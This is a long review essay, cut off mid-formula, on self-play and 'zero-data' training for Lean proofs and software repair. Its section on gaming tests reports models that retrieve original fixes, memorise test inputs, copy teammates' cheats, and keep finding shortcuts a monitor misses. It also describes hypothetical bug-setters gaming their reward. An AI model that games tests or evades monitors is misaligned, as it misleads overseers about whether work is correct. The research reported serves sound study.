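The Guide's judgement also comes largely from people. The Guide is a language model that learned from human text before it learned to write Lean proofs. Bailey and colleagues wrote its scoring rules by hand after a long trial run, in which they checked the proposer's statements for flaws and told the Guide to mark down statements that had them.

Some of this could be automated. A program can measure a statement's length without any knowledge of mathematics. Bailey and colleagues suggest training the Guide by rewarding it for favouring statements that soon lead to a solution of the target. Relevance would then be judged more on the system's own experience and less on human opinion.

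That would still leave the choice of targets. Minimo treats difficulty as the goal, but there are unlimited difficult theorems that interest no one. One could try to define interest without people, for example by favouring short statements that help to prove many others. A system following such a rule might well rediscover important ideas, since mathematicians value theorems partly for their uses elsewhere. But somebody would have to decide that this was the right rule, and the obvious test would be whether mathematicians liked the results. Hubert and colleagues say that giving AI a sense of mathematical taste or beauty remains an open question. They also distinguish solving problems with a fixed library of concepts, which AlphaProof does, from inventing new concepts, which research often requires.

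### The proofs of 2026

AI systems have since gone far beyond olympiad problems. In September, an Anthropic model wrote a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long, in 11 days. This was an enormous feat of translation, since the proof follows a 1995 exposition of the human argument, according to *FLT* (2026), a post on mathematician Kevin Buzzard's Xena blog.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, was new. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released it on November 20 as 17 million lines of Lean, with no written paper. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, records that dozens of people compiled it within a day and that several independent checkers accepted it. The proof also covers a more general hypothesis about a family of related functions.

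This answers one of the main worries about learning from human data, that a system trained on human mathematics could never go beyond it. Nobody had a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for the model to imitate. The model's proof is also probably longer than all the Lean code people have ever written, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). Much of the skill needed to write it must therefore have come from sources other than human Lean proofs, such as practice with the checker or knowledge carried over from ordinary mathematics and code.

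The proof is much weaker evidence that AI doesn't need human mathematics. The model that produced it had learned from mathematical writing, and the argument relies on earlier human discoveries. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, writes that on first analysis the proof appears to use the full power of modern work on arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program, a far-reaching set of connections between number theory and other areas. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, has been compiling a list of the published results the proof uses and writing a readable account, which is still incomplete after 265 pages.

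A mathematician also guided the work. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and credits Claude, Anthropic's model, with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The collaboration took months. Such guidance isn't always necessary, though somebody still has to choose the problem. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises a Quanta report that most of the 377 results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt each.

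Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, expects the methods to generalise to "anything you can definitely test" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). If so, having a good test may matter more than how much people already know about a subject. The Riemann proof supports only part of this, because mathematics has both an unusually exact test and centuries of human work to learn from. We would learn more from a subject with an exact test and little human writing.

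### When the formal statement is wrong

Lean guarantees that a proof establishes the formal statement, but that statement may not match what its author meant. Buzzard gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). By Fermat's Last Theorem, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3 and a, b and c are positive whole numbers. The obvious way to write this in Lean uses natural numbers for a, b and c, which in Lean include zero. That version is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

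A mistake that makes a formal statement false is easier to notice, because nobody can prove the statement. A mistake that makes it too easy to prove is more dangerous. If the assumptions contradict each other, any conclusion follows, and Lean will correctly accept the proof. Hubert and colleagues found both kinds of mistake in the standard high-school benchmark and corrected them before testing AlphaProof. Statements with either kind of mistake still provide valid practice during training, but the mistakes become a problem when someone relies on the theorem.

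The Riemann hypothesis was a favourable case because its formal statement was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's library proved exactly that statement. OpenAI's October results show what can go wrong without such checks. Of the roughly 290 that came with Lean code, Buzzard counts around 38 in which the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never said that the code covered everything. One of these papers claims to settle a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only one of the paper's corollaries.

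A formal proof may also differ from the written proof it accompanies. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a true statement about a cubic polynomial with a wrong proof, which factorised the polynomial incorrectly, and asked for the same argument in Lean. The chatbot returned a valid proof with the correct factors, so Lean had verified the theorem but not the argument they supplied. They found similar mismatches between the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. One estimate in the written version uses four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version needs five. They don't claim that the written proof is wrong, only that the Lean code doesn't verify its reasoning.

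Checking a statement by eye gets harder as the mathematics gets more advanced. Buzzard reports that a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions that Mathlib doesn't yet have. The company Axiom recently announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library that AI wrote, and Buzzard hasn't yet met anyone who claims to have checked them all carefully. Buzzard thinks the best evidence that the definitions are right is that Axiom's system proved the theorem.

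## Code, where programs can be run but intentions are only partly specified

A Lean proof covers every case in its theorem, but running a program shows only what it does on the inputs tested. A computer can confirm in milliseconds that a sorting function turns [3, 1, 2] into [1, 2, 3]. A function that always returns [1, 2, 3] would also pass that test. More tests would catch this error, but they couldn't show whether the user wanted duplicates removed if the user never specified it.

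Tests for real software have subtler gaps. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, measures how well a model fixes problems reported in open-source projects. It scores each fix, or patch, with the tests the project's developers wrote for their own fix. *Probe to Generate* (2026) gives an example from Django, a Python framework for building websites. A change to the function escape() also required a change to urlize(), a function that processes web addresses. The tests checked only escape(), so a patch that didn't change urlize() passed.

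According to *SWE-ABS* (2026), a correct patch must pass such tests, but a wrong one may pass too. In practice, correct patches sometimes fail. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the Qwen Team at Alibaba, describes tests that require a typo in the output because the original developer made one, and task descriptions that refer to private Slack discussions. The paper also points out that people often can't say everything they want from a program until they see one that gets it wrong.

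A computer can therefore determine what a program does much more easily than what it should do. The first attempts to train on code without human-written problems used only questions about what programs do.

### Puzzles that Python can mark

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained a language model on programming puzzles that it set for itself. One model acted as both proposer and solver. The proposer wrote a short program and an input, and Python ran the program to find the output. The solver then had to work out one of the three from the others. Suppose the program doubles a number and adds one:

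- In deduction, the solver sees the program and the input 5, and predicts the output, 11.
- In abduction, it sees the program and the output 11, and finds an input that produces it. Any input that works is correct.
- In induction, it sees some inputs with their outputs and a short description, and writes the program. Python tests the answer on further inputs that the solver hasn't seen, so memorising the examples doesn't help.

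The proposer's reward is close to the difficulty reward in Self-Guided Self-Play, with s again the share of attempts that succeed:

r = 1 − s if 0 < s < 1, and r = 0 if s is 0 or 1.

A puzzle that the solver gets right in six of eight attempts earns 0.25. The solver earns 1 for a correct answer, and both roles lose points for answers in the wrong format.

The researchers supplied one example program, which returned its input unchanged, and say the model could have started without it. But the model had already learned from human text and code, so "zero data" describes only the RL stage. The table compares average scores on standard benchmarks for Absolute Zero and for RL on human-curated problems, using two versions of the same 7-billion-parameter model.

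| Starting model | RL training | Code | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | None | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| Coding | 22,000 curated coding problems | 60.0 | 28.5 | 44.3 |
| Coding | Absolute Zero | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
| General | None | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| General | 57,000 curated mathematics problems | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| General | Absolute Zero | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |

Absolute Zero's score of 50.4 was a record for models of this size, 1.8 points above the previous best, but the models compared had different starting models. When training began from the general model, Absolute Zero scored 1.8 points below a model trained with RL on curated mathematics problems. It's still striking that training on code puzzles raised mathematics scores by 11 to 15 points, while training on curated coding problems raised them by less than 5. Larger models also improved more, with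 overall gains of 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters, 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion.

The method is less like AlphaZero than the term "self-play" suggests. In *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) regard it as an automatic curriculum and point out that the proposer and solver aren't playing a zero-sum game, so they have no equilibrium to move towards as there is in Go. The model can learn from the curriculum because Python can easily run a program forwards, while predicting the result or working backwards from it is hard for the model. The researchers found that how much a model could learn from the puzzles varied substantially between the three types and from one round of training to the next.

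### Keeping bad puzzles out

Absolute Zero admits a puzzle to training only if the program runs without errors, avoids certain risky software packages, and gives the same output twice. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this kind of filter matters by training a 4-billion-parameter model to predict the outputs of programs it had written, with and without the requirement that each program run and give the same output twice.

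The researchers also varied the solver's reward. In some runs, the solver earned a point for the correct output. In others, it answered each puzzle 16 times, and each answer's reward was the fraction of the 16 that matched it. If 12 answers agreed, each of those 12 earned 0.75, whether or not it was correct. The researchers then repeated the experiment in a tiny language with 15 operators, in which every valid expression evaluates to exactly one whole number.

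| Filter | Solver's reward | Accuracy in Python | Accuracy in the tiny language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 14% | 53% |
| On | Correct output | 71% | 61% |
| On | Agreement | 67% | 60–63% |
| Off | Correct output | Under 1% | 50–58% |
| Off | Agreement | Under 1% | 18–38% |

Every reward worked with the filter, including the one that never used the correct output, but no reward worked in Python without it. The proposer began to write programs whose output depended on random ordering or on how Python displays decimals, so even rewards for the correct output became uninformative. Such programs can't exist in the tiny language, where a solver rewarded for correct outputs without the filter stayed near its starting level. A solver rewarded for agreement got worse in both languages because it learned to give the same wrong answer every time.

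A low rate of filter errors harmed training before test accuracy fell noticeably. When the filter let in 5% of the puzzles it should have rejected, the gap between the solver's agreement and its actual accuracy in training rose from 0.16 to 0.44, while accuracy on separate test puzzles barely changed. Test accuracy was still 65% when the filter let in 20% of these puzzles, but only 0.4% when it let in 40%.

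The experiment used one small model and short puzzles, and the filter checks only that a puzzle has a definite answer, not that it is useful for learning. Even the runs with a strict filter eventually stalled. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposer's puzzles were entering the training pool, and Pu and colleagues suggest occasionally adding outside tasks.

### Breaking and repairing real software

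Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, object to learning from an interpreter alone. They argue that a person who interacted only with Python could master every detail of the language, but couldn't deduce from it the knowledge and experience that programmers have put into real codebases. How a payment system handles refunds, for example, doesn't follow from the rules of Python the way good moves follow from the rules of Go.

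Self-play SWE-RL starts with real software projects. One 32-billion-parameter model plays two roles. In the first, it explores a project, works out how to run its tests, breaks the code, and deletes or weakens some of the tests that would reveal the damage. In the second, it receives the broken project and the original versions of those tests, and has to repair the code so that all the relevant tests pass. It gets no plain-language description of the bug.

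Before the solver sees a bug, a program checks that:

- the chosen tests exist in the original project and pass on the original code;
- the bug changes at least a set number of files and makes a set number of those tests fail;
- weakening the tests hides some of the failures;
- every changed file contributes to the bug. The program restores one file at a time, and at least one failing test must pass again each time.

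The system also deletes the project's version history before the solver starts and restores the original tests before scoring a repair, so the solver can't pass by copying old code from the history or changing the tests. A failed repair can become a new problem, because it leaves the code broken in a different way.

The bug-setter's reward is −1 for an invalid bug and −0.8 for a valid one that the solver always or never repairs. Otherwise it is 1 − 1.8s, where s is again the share of attempts that succeed. A bug repaired in two of eight attempts gives a reward of 0.55.

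Self-play raised the model's score by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked problems, and by 7.8 points on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. Throughout training, the self-play model also scored higher than a copy of the same starting model trained in the same software environments on human-written issue reports and their tests. It did so even though the benchmarks describe problems in ordinary language and self-play training included no such descriptions.

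This is good evidence that self-made bugs can replace human issue reports as a source of problems. The agent still relied on people for the projects and their tests. When the researchers just asked for bugs, the model made trivial one-line changes, such as replacing a 0 with a 1. Results were better when it was told to remove large pieces of code, and best when it could also undo past changes from the project's history, which records what human developers found worth fixing.

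Rewarding the bug-setter for bugs of the right difficulty worked only slightly better than giving it +1 for any valid bug and −1 for any invalid one. Wei and colleagues suspect that a single success rate is too noisy for the bug-setter to learn what made a bug hard. As in the experiments on filtering puzzles, checking that problems were valid seems to have mattered more than the details of the reward.

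### A problem-setter that stops teaching

Wei and colleagues argue that more self-play could make results worse in code, though it usually helps in Go. The bug-setter gets the highest reward when the solver succeeds about 20% of the time, and it can reach that rate without teaching the solver anything. If it can write its own tests, it could write one that passes at random 20% of the time. Requiring tests to give consistent results doesn't fully solve the problem, since a test could pass or fail depending on the text of the submitted code, which differs from one attempt to the next. Even with fixed tests, the bug-setter could insert code that fails at random and make the codebase too confusing for the solver to find it.

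A bug-setter that relies less on tricks could still keep producing one kind of difficulty. If the solver struggles with long multiplication, the bug-setter can keep adding digits as the solver improves. The problems will then always be at the right level, but the solver will learn only long multiplication.

The researchers present these strategies as theoretical, not as observed behaviour. As a remedy, they propose basing problems on many real projects and stopping self-play before the bug-setter moves far from its original instructions. They also advise against using self-play to improve a model's natural language, for the same reason that it can't teach Diplomacy players English.

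### When every attempt fails

Results from late 2026 seem to disagree about how much a model can learn from self-generated tasks. In *SWE-growth* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a 30-billion-parameter model made four attempts at each of 63 bugs produced by self-play. All four attempts failed on 47 of the bugs and all four succeeded on 3. The RL method compares each attempt's reward with the average for the same bug, so the model learns nothing from a bug when all four rewards are equal. By this count, 79.4% of the bugs were useless for training.

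A stronger teacher model repaired 17 of the 47 bugs at least once in four attempts. Liang and colleagues trained the student to imitate the teacher's successful repairs, then used RL on the bugs the student could now sometimes repair. The table shows scores after the final round of the main experiment.

| Training | SWE-bench Pro | TerminalBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7% | 11.0% |
| Self-play without a teacher | 29.1% | 13.1% |
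| Self-play with a teacher's repairs added | 29.9% | 14.7% |
| SWE-growth | 31.7% | 17.2% |

TerminalBench measures performance on command-line tasks, which none of the training covered. SWE-growth's advantage over the third row comes from choosing tasks where the teacher still outperforms the student. Even a teacher that solved slightly fewer SWE-bench Pro problems than the student helped, because it could solve some that the student couldn't.

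The 79.4% depends on the number of attempts. If a model repairs a bug 5% of the time, four attempts all fail 81% of the time, but 32 all fail only 19% of the time. The student's 1.4-point gain without a teacher doesn't contradict the much larger gains from Self-play SWE-RL, because the student started with just 101 source issues, and Self-play SWE-RL used a different model and eight attempts per bug.

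*Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) does without a teacher by giving credit for partial success. Its proposer explores an environment, proposes a task and carries it out, saving the environment's state at useful checkpoints along the way. The solver gets full reward for reaching the same final state; if it fails, its reward is the fraction of checkpoints it reached. Four failed attempts that reach none, one, one and two of three checkpoints get 0, 0.33, 0.33 and 0.67, so RL can learn from the differences between them.

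| Training | AppWorld | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.2% | 17.1% | 7.0% |
| Explorer-Zero | 59.7% | 85.1% | 42.9% |
| RL on human-written tasks | 62.7% | 95.7% | 49.6% |
| Explorer-Zero, then human-written tasks | 69.2% | 98.6% | 63.3% |

AppWorld, where an agent operates simulated apps through their programming interfaces, is the closest of the three environments to coding. The other two are text-based simulations of a household and of school science. Explorer-Zero came within 3 points of training on human-written tasks on AppWorld, using a 30-billion-parameter model, but trailed by 7 and 11 points on the other two, using a 4-billion-parameter model. Self-play followed by human-written tasks did best on all three, though it also involved more training.

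On AppWorld, a proposer that wrote tasks without first trying them reached only 29.5%, while one that carried out its own tasks reached 45.8%. Checkpoints accounted for the rest of the improvement. However, people had built the apps and filled them with data.

These two studies disagree less than their headline results suggest. Both found that many tasks provide no learning signal when only complete success is rewarded. SWE-growth added demonstrations, as AlphaStar's designers did, while Explorer-Zero added intermediate rewards, as OpenAI Five's designers did. Intermediate rewards are easier to define for a task that consists of visible changes to a set of apps than for a code repair, because a half-finished repair may change nothing that a test can detect.

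### Weak tests do most harm on hard problems

A program can pass its tests and still be wrong, a possibility the argument so far has ignored. Suppose a model makes 10,000 attempts at hard programming problems and gets 5% right. All 500 correct programs pass the tests, but so do 3% of the 9,500 wrong ones, or 285. So 36% of the 785 rewarded programs are wrong, and training makes the model more likely to write similar wrong programs.

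The same tests would do little harm on easier problems. If half the attempts were right, only 3% of the rewarded ones would be wrong, compared with 75% if only 1% of attempts were right. This is a problem for self-play, because proposers earn more for problems with low success rates. Even if the solver never answered a problem correctly, eight attempts would have a 22% chance of including at least one false pass. The proposer would then usually earn a high reward for what looked like a hard but solvable problem.

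Auditors have measured what share of passing patches are wrong, which corresponds to the 36% in this example rather than the 3%. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reviews an audit of 877 patches from three systems that had passed SWE-bench Verified. Running all the developers' tests, instead of the benchmark's selection, showed that 68 of the patches (7.8%) were wrong. Automatically generated tests showed that 260 patches behaved differently from the human fix. The auditors examined 77 of these by hand and judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, but couldn't decide about the other 51.

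Tests for programming contests are stricter because they are designed to catch wrong solutions. In *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026), the full hidden tests of the coding site LeetCode rejected only 4 of 216 passing repairs, or 1.9%. Neither figure comes from a model in the middle of training, which would have had thousands of chances to find what the tests miss.

### How often models game the tests

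A model can pass weak tests by accident, or it can learn to look for ways around them. *The Verification Horizon* tracked such workarounds during RL on software repairs. The Qwen Team had already removed later changes from each project's history and turned off internet access where a task didn't need it, but the model still found shortcuts, such as looking up the original fix. Only 4.3% of attempts in the training data retrieved an existing solution, but 72% of those passed, compared with 60% of all attempts, so RL could reinforce the habit.

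The team then trained one model with a monitor that reviewed every command and penalised suspicious ones, and another without it. On average across three versions of SWE-bench, 28.57% of the unmonitored model's attempts passed using a shortcut that the monitor recognised. With the monitor, this fell to 0.56%, and the share that passed without a recognised shortcut rose from 40% to 61%. The monitor also defined what counted as a shortcut, so these figures would miss any it didn't recognise. The team kept adding patterns to the monitor during training because the model kept finding new methods.

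*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 30 large projects, from a small data parser to an operating system. The agents could see tests for individual features, while hidden tests checked whether the features worked together, which the instructions required. Every agent passed nearly all the visible tests. The gap between visible and hidden scores grew with project size, in the worst cases by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code.

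On SpecBench, one agent submitted a "compiler" that was a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs. But many failures came from features that worked separately but didn't share information properly, which is at least as likely to be poor engineering as gaming. This may explain why weaker models did worse on SpecBench, while stronger models generally cheated more on *ImpossibleBench* (2025). No honest solution can pass *ImpossibleBench*, so a high score requires both a willingness to cheat and the skill to do it.

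Instructions and teammates' behavior also affect whether agents cheat. In experiments with six leading models, described in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. In the first round, 33% cheated. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% did. More encouragingly, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) describes a report that found the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

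### Asking the person who wanted the program

Better automatic checks can capture more of what people want. For web pages, the Qwen Team first used a language model to judge the code and screenshots. The model being trained learned to raise its score by writing longer and longer code. A judge that clicked through the page in a browser avoided this problem, but it still needed a list of what the page was supposed to do.

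The team also used users' reactions to check the assistant's work. It collected 125,528 working sessions between senior engineers at its company and a coding assistant, and used a language model to label the engineers' reactions. After the opening request, 76.6% of their messages were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive, since satisfied people usually move on to the next request. Training on this feedback improved results on all five of the team's internal benchmarks, by 13.3 points on one.

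Faulty execution accounted for 57% of the complaints, and better tests might have caught many of those faults. Another 21% arose because the assistant had misunderstood the request. If the assistant had written its own tests from the same misunderstanding, its code could have passed them all.

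## What pretraining on human text contributes to methods called zero-data

Like Absolute Zero, most methods that their developers call "zero-data" or "data-free" begin with a language model that has already learned from human text. The starting point matters because RL can only strengthen behaviour that a model sometimes produces. If a model solves a problem with probability p, its chance of solving it at least once in k independent attempts is

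1 − (1 − p)^k.

At a success rate of 5%, 64 attempts include at least one success 96% of the time. At a success rate of one in a million, they do so only 0.006% of the time, and a trainer would need about a million attempts to get a success to reward. Recordings of human games raised the success rate to a useful level in StarCraft, and pretraining does the same for language models.

Labels such as "data-free" can obscure what a model has already learned from human text. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025) had one copy of a model write instructions and another follow them. The model was a version of Llama that Meta had already trained to follow instructions, and a second trained model scored the answers. After self-play, the model won 40.6% of comparisons with its starting version, against 40.9% after RL on a standard collection of instructions. (Ties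 were possible, and the starting version would beat itself a third of the time.) Self-play therefore replaced that collection of instructions, but not anything the two models had learned earlier.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

Before 2025, developers usually taught language models to reason by having them imitate worked solutions. DeepSeek suspected that human solutions limit what a model can discover, so it skipped this step when training DeepSeek-R1-Zero, as *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes. The base model wrote 16 responses to each question, and a program rewarded them for correct final answers and the right format, but not for the reasoning.

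The RL algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each response's reward, rᵢ, with the rewards of the other responses to the same question:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation.

Training makes responses with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. Ignoring the format reward, if two of the 16 answers are right, A is +2.65 for each right answer and −0.38 for each wrong one. If all 16 are wrong, every A is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

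R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts during training. Its accuracy on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor. Its responses became longer, and it increasingly checked its own work and tried alternative approaches. The starting accuracy is as important as the final one. At a 15.6% success rate, 16 attempts at a question include at least one correct answer 93% of the time, so the base model already produced many correct answers for RL to reinforce.

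That ability came from 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. According to the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (*Nature*, 2025), these contained a lot of mathematics and code, and therefore many examples of reasoning. Some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. People also supplied problems and answer keys, including 26,000 mathematics questions, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems, some of which a program had generated. R1-Zero therefore did without demonstrations only in the RL stage.

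DeepSeek had first tried the same approach on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, and they made no meaningful progress on the AIME. It concluded that RL needs a large enough base model. Size can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen2-Math, a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics, reached 22.3% after RL, compared with 7.9% for the conventionally trained version. DeepSeek chose Qwen2-Math because it came out before OpenAI's first reasoning model, so it couldn't have learned to reason from that model's output.

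### Solving a problem once in 256 attempts

R1-Zero may have improved because RL gave the model new abilities, or because RL made it use its existing abilities more reliably. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to separate these explanations using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, and pass@k with a large k gives an idea of which problems the model can solve at all.

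RL can raise a model's average accuracy while reducing the number of problems it can solve given many attempts. Suppose a base model solves problem A 10% of the time and problem B 2% of the time, and RL raises A to 90% but drops B to zero. Average accuracy rises from 6% to 45%. But in 256 attempts, the base model almost certainly solves both problems, while the trained model solves only A, so pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

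Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and image-based problems. The trained models were better at k = 1, but their base models overtook them as k reached the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. For two AIME problems, the researchers also found that the trained model's responses had high probability under the base model, which suggests that the base model could have written them itself.

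A model given 256 attempts at an AIME problem can reach the right answer by luck. Answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time. The researchers therefore read the base model's reasoning on the hardest AIME problems it had solved, and found at least one valid solution for five of the six they could judge. The programming results are stronger evidence, since a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

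By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model that learned from the responses of R1, a stronger model, did better than its base model at every k. In DeepSeek's own comparison, a 32-billion-parameter model scored 47.0% on the AIME after RL and 72.6% after imitating R1. A teacher's response can contain a step that the student would almost never try on its own.

Yue and colleagues conclude that RL of this kind doesn't add new reasoning abilities. They have good evidence that it often reduces the number of problems a model can solve overall. But pass@k is an average over problems, so a model that gained ten problems and lost twenty would score the same as one that only lost ten. A high pass@256 is also of limited use to anyone who can't tell which of the 256 answers is right.

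### Gains hidden by losses

One reply is that the training runs were too short. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that ProRL, a project that trained for longer, kept extending what its model could solve on some difficult programming tasks and unfamiliar problems but plateaued on others. It concludes that the limit depends on the base model, the task and the length of training.

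In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a checker supplies the rewards. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng et al., 2026) attributes the loss of diversity in a model's answers to how trainers allocate practice. The paper's standard setup makes eight attempts at each problem. If one succeeds, the success rate is probably near one in eight, and 256 attempts would almost certainly include a success. More practice on that problem can't raise pass@256, the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts, but it makes the model's answers less varied. Between the fifth and twentieth pass through the training problems, average accuracy on two benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

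Chen and colleagues also followed the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, but the model stopped solving a larger number of other problems. Calling the failed problems "unsolvable" is a little strong, since a model with a success rate of one in 1,000 would fail all 256 attempts 77% of the time.

The remedy gives the most weight to problems the model failed in all eight attempts and none to those it already solves often. Each wrong answer scores −1 and isn't compared with the rest of the group, as it would be in GRPO, so the model can learn from eight failures by moving away from the answers it tried. The table compares this weighted training with a standard RL method.

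| Benchmark | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, weighted | Pass@256, base | Pass@256, standard RL | Pass@256, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.5% | 75.6% | 96.2% | 92.0% | 96.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 28.5% | 37.1% | 78.5% | 68.7% | 78.5% |
| MinervaMath | 24.4% | 37.1% | 80.9% | 72.4% | 81.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 7.4% | 9.9% | 53.3% | 50.0% | 63.3% |

Weighted training made the model more accurate without narrowing its reach, so the narrowing that Yue and colleagues found isn't inevitable. The evidence that RL extends a model's reach is weaker. Weighted training clearly beat the base model at 256 attempts only on AIME 2025, where the 10-point gain is three problems out of 30. All of these results come from one 7-billion-parameter model and one training set.

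*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) tests whether RL is limited to the base model's abilities, using artificial sequences so that the researchers could control what the base model was likely to produce. RL taught behaviours that the base model had almost no chance of producing, provided that the reward was accurate and frequent enough. Similarly, in StarCraft, rewards for partial progress made an otherwise hopeless search feasible. The paper's result shows that RL is not inherently limited to the base model's abilities. However, mathematics training usually rewards only the final answer, so it may still be limited in this way in practice.

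Other researchers have examined the networks' internal representations. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features related to reasoning that were absent early in RL and clearly present by the end. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that RL changes a model's final outputs but leaves its internal representations of arithmetic errors largely unchanged. These findings are compatible because they concern different parts of what a network represents. Neither finding settles whether a model can solve problems it previously could not, since a new internal feature might only make an old method more reliable.

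Part of the dispute is over what counts as "new". A useful test is whether the trained model solves problems that the base model couldn't solve in any practical number of attempts. This is more useful than asking whether the base model could ever produce the solution, because a language model gives every possible string some probability, however small. By that stricter standard, RL never adds anything new.

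### Random rewards

Some improvements during RL have little to do with the reward. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, and its accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. According to the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026), Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards.

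*Spurious Rewards* attributes the gain to clipping, the part of GRPO that limits how far an update can change the probability of each word. If the limit is a 20% increase, a word with a probability of 1% reaches its limit at 1.2%, but a word at 90% can never reach its limit of 108%. The limit holds back rare words more than common ones, so random rewards can strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen tends to write code while solving mathematics problems, which seems to help it. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* reports that the share of responses using code rose from about 65% to over 90%.

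Memorization may be a simpler explanation. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems word for word, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) suggests that random rewards lead Qwen to retrieve stored answers instead of working them out. The gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, and on a benchmark the model couldn't have seen, only correct rewards produced stable gains. However, *Checking the Checkers* covers work that found gains in models outside the Qwen family and argues that the effect of clipping is too small to explain them.

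*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) provides the clearest evidence that the model's earlier training matters. Two saved versions of an OLMo-2 model learned from the same responses and the same random rewards, but the outcomes differed, so the difference must have come from what each version had learned before.

A run with random rewards serves as a control, like the placebo group in a drug trial. If the model improves nearly as much as it does with correct rewards, most of the improvement on that model and benchmark doesn't depend on correct feedback. Correct rewards may still help in other settings. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, random rewards on a broad range of prompts made the model's output more random and destroyed many of its abilities.

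These results also complicate the dispute over new abilities, because most of the mathematics experiments by Yue and colleagues, and all the main experiments by Chen and colleagues, used Qwen2.5 models. A base model that has memorized half of MATH-500 may solve 96% of it in 256 attempts partly by recall. Results on AIME 2025 deserve more weight because it didn't exist when Qwen2.5-Math came out.

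### Two networks that start from nothing

*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) removed human text from pretraining as well. Two small networks, a generator and a learner, start with random weights. The generator writes short programs in a minimal programming language that can express any computation. Every string of instructions in this language runs without error and outputs bytes. The learner trains to predict each next byte.

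The researchers first considered rewarding the generator for sequences that the learner found hard to predict. Random bytes are as hard to predict as anything can be, but they teach nothing. They settled on a reward that, leaving out a scaling factor for each weight, is

r = | g · δ |,

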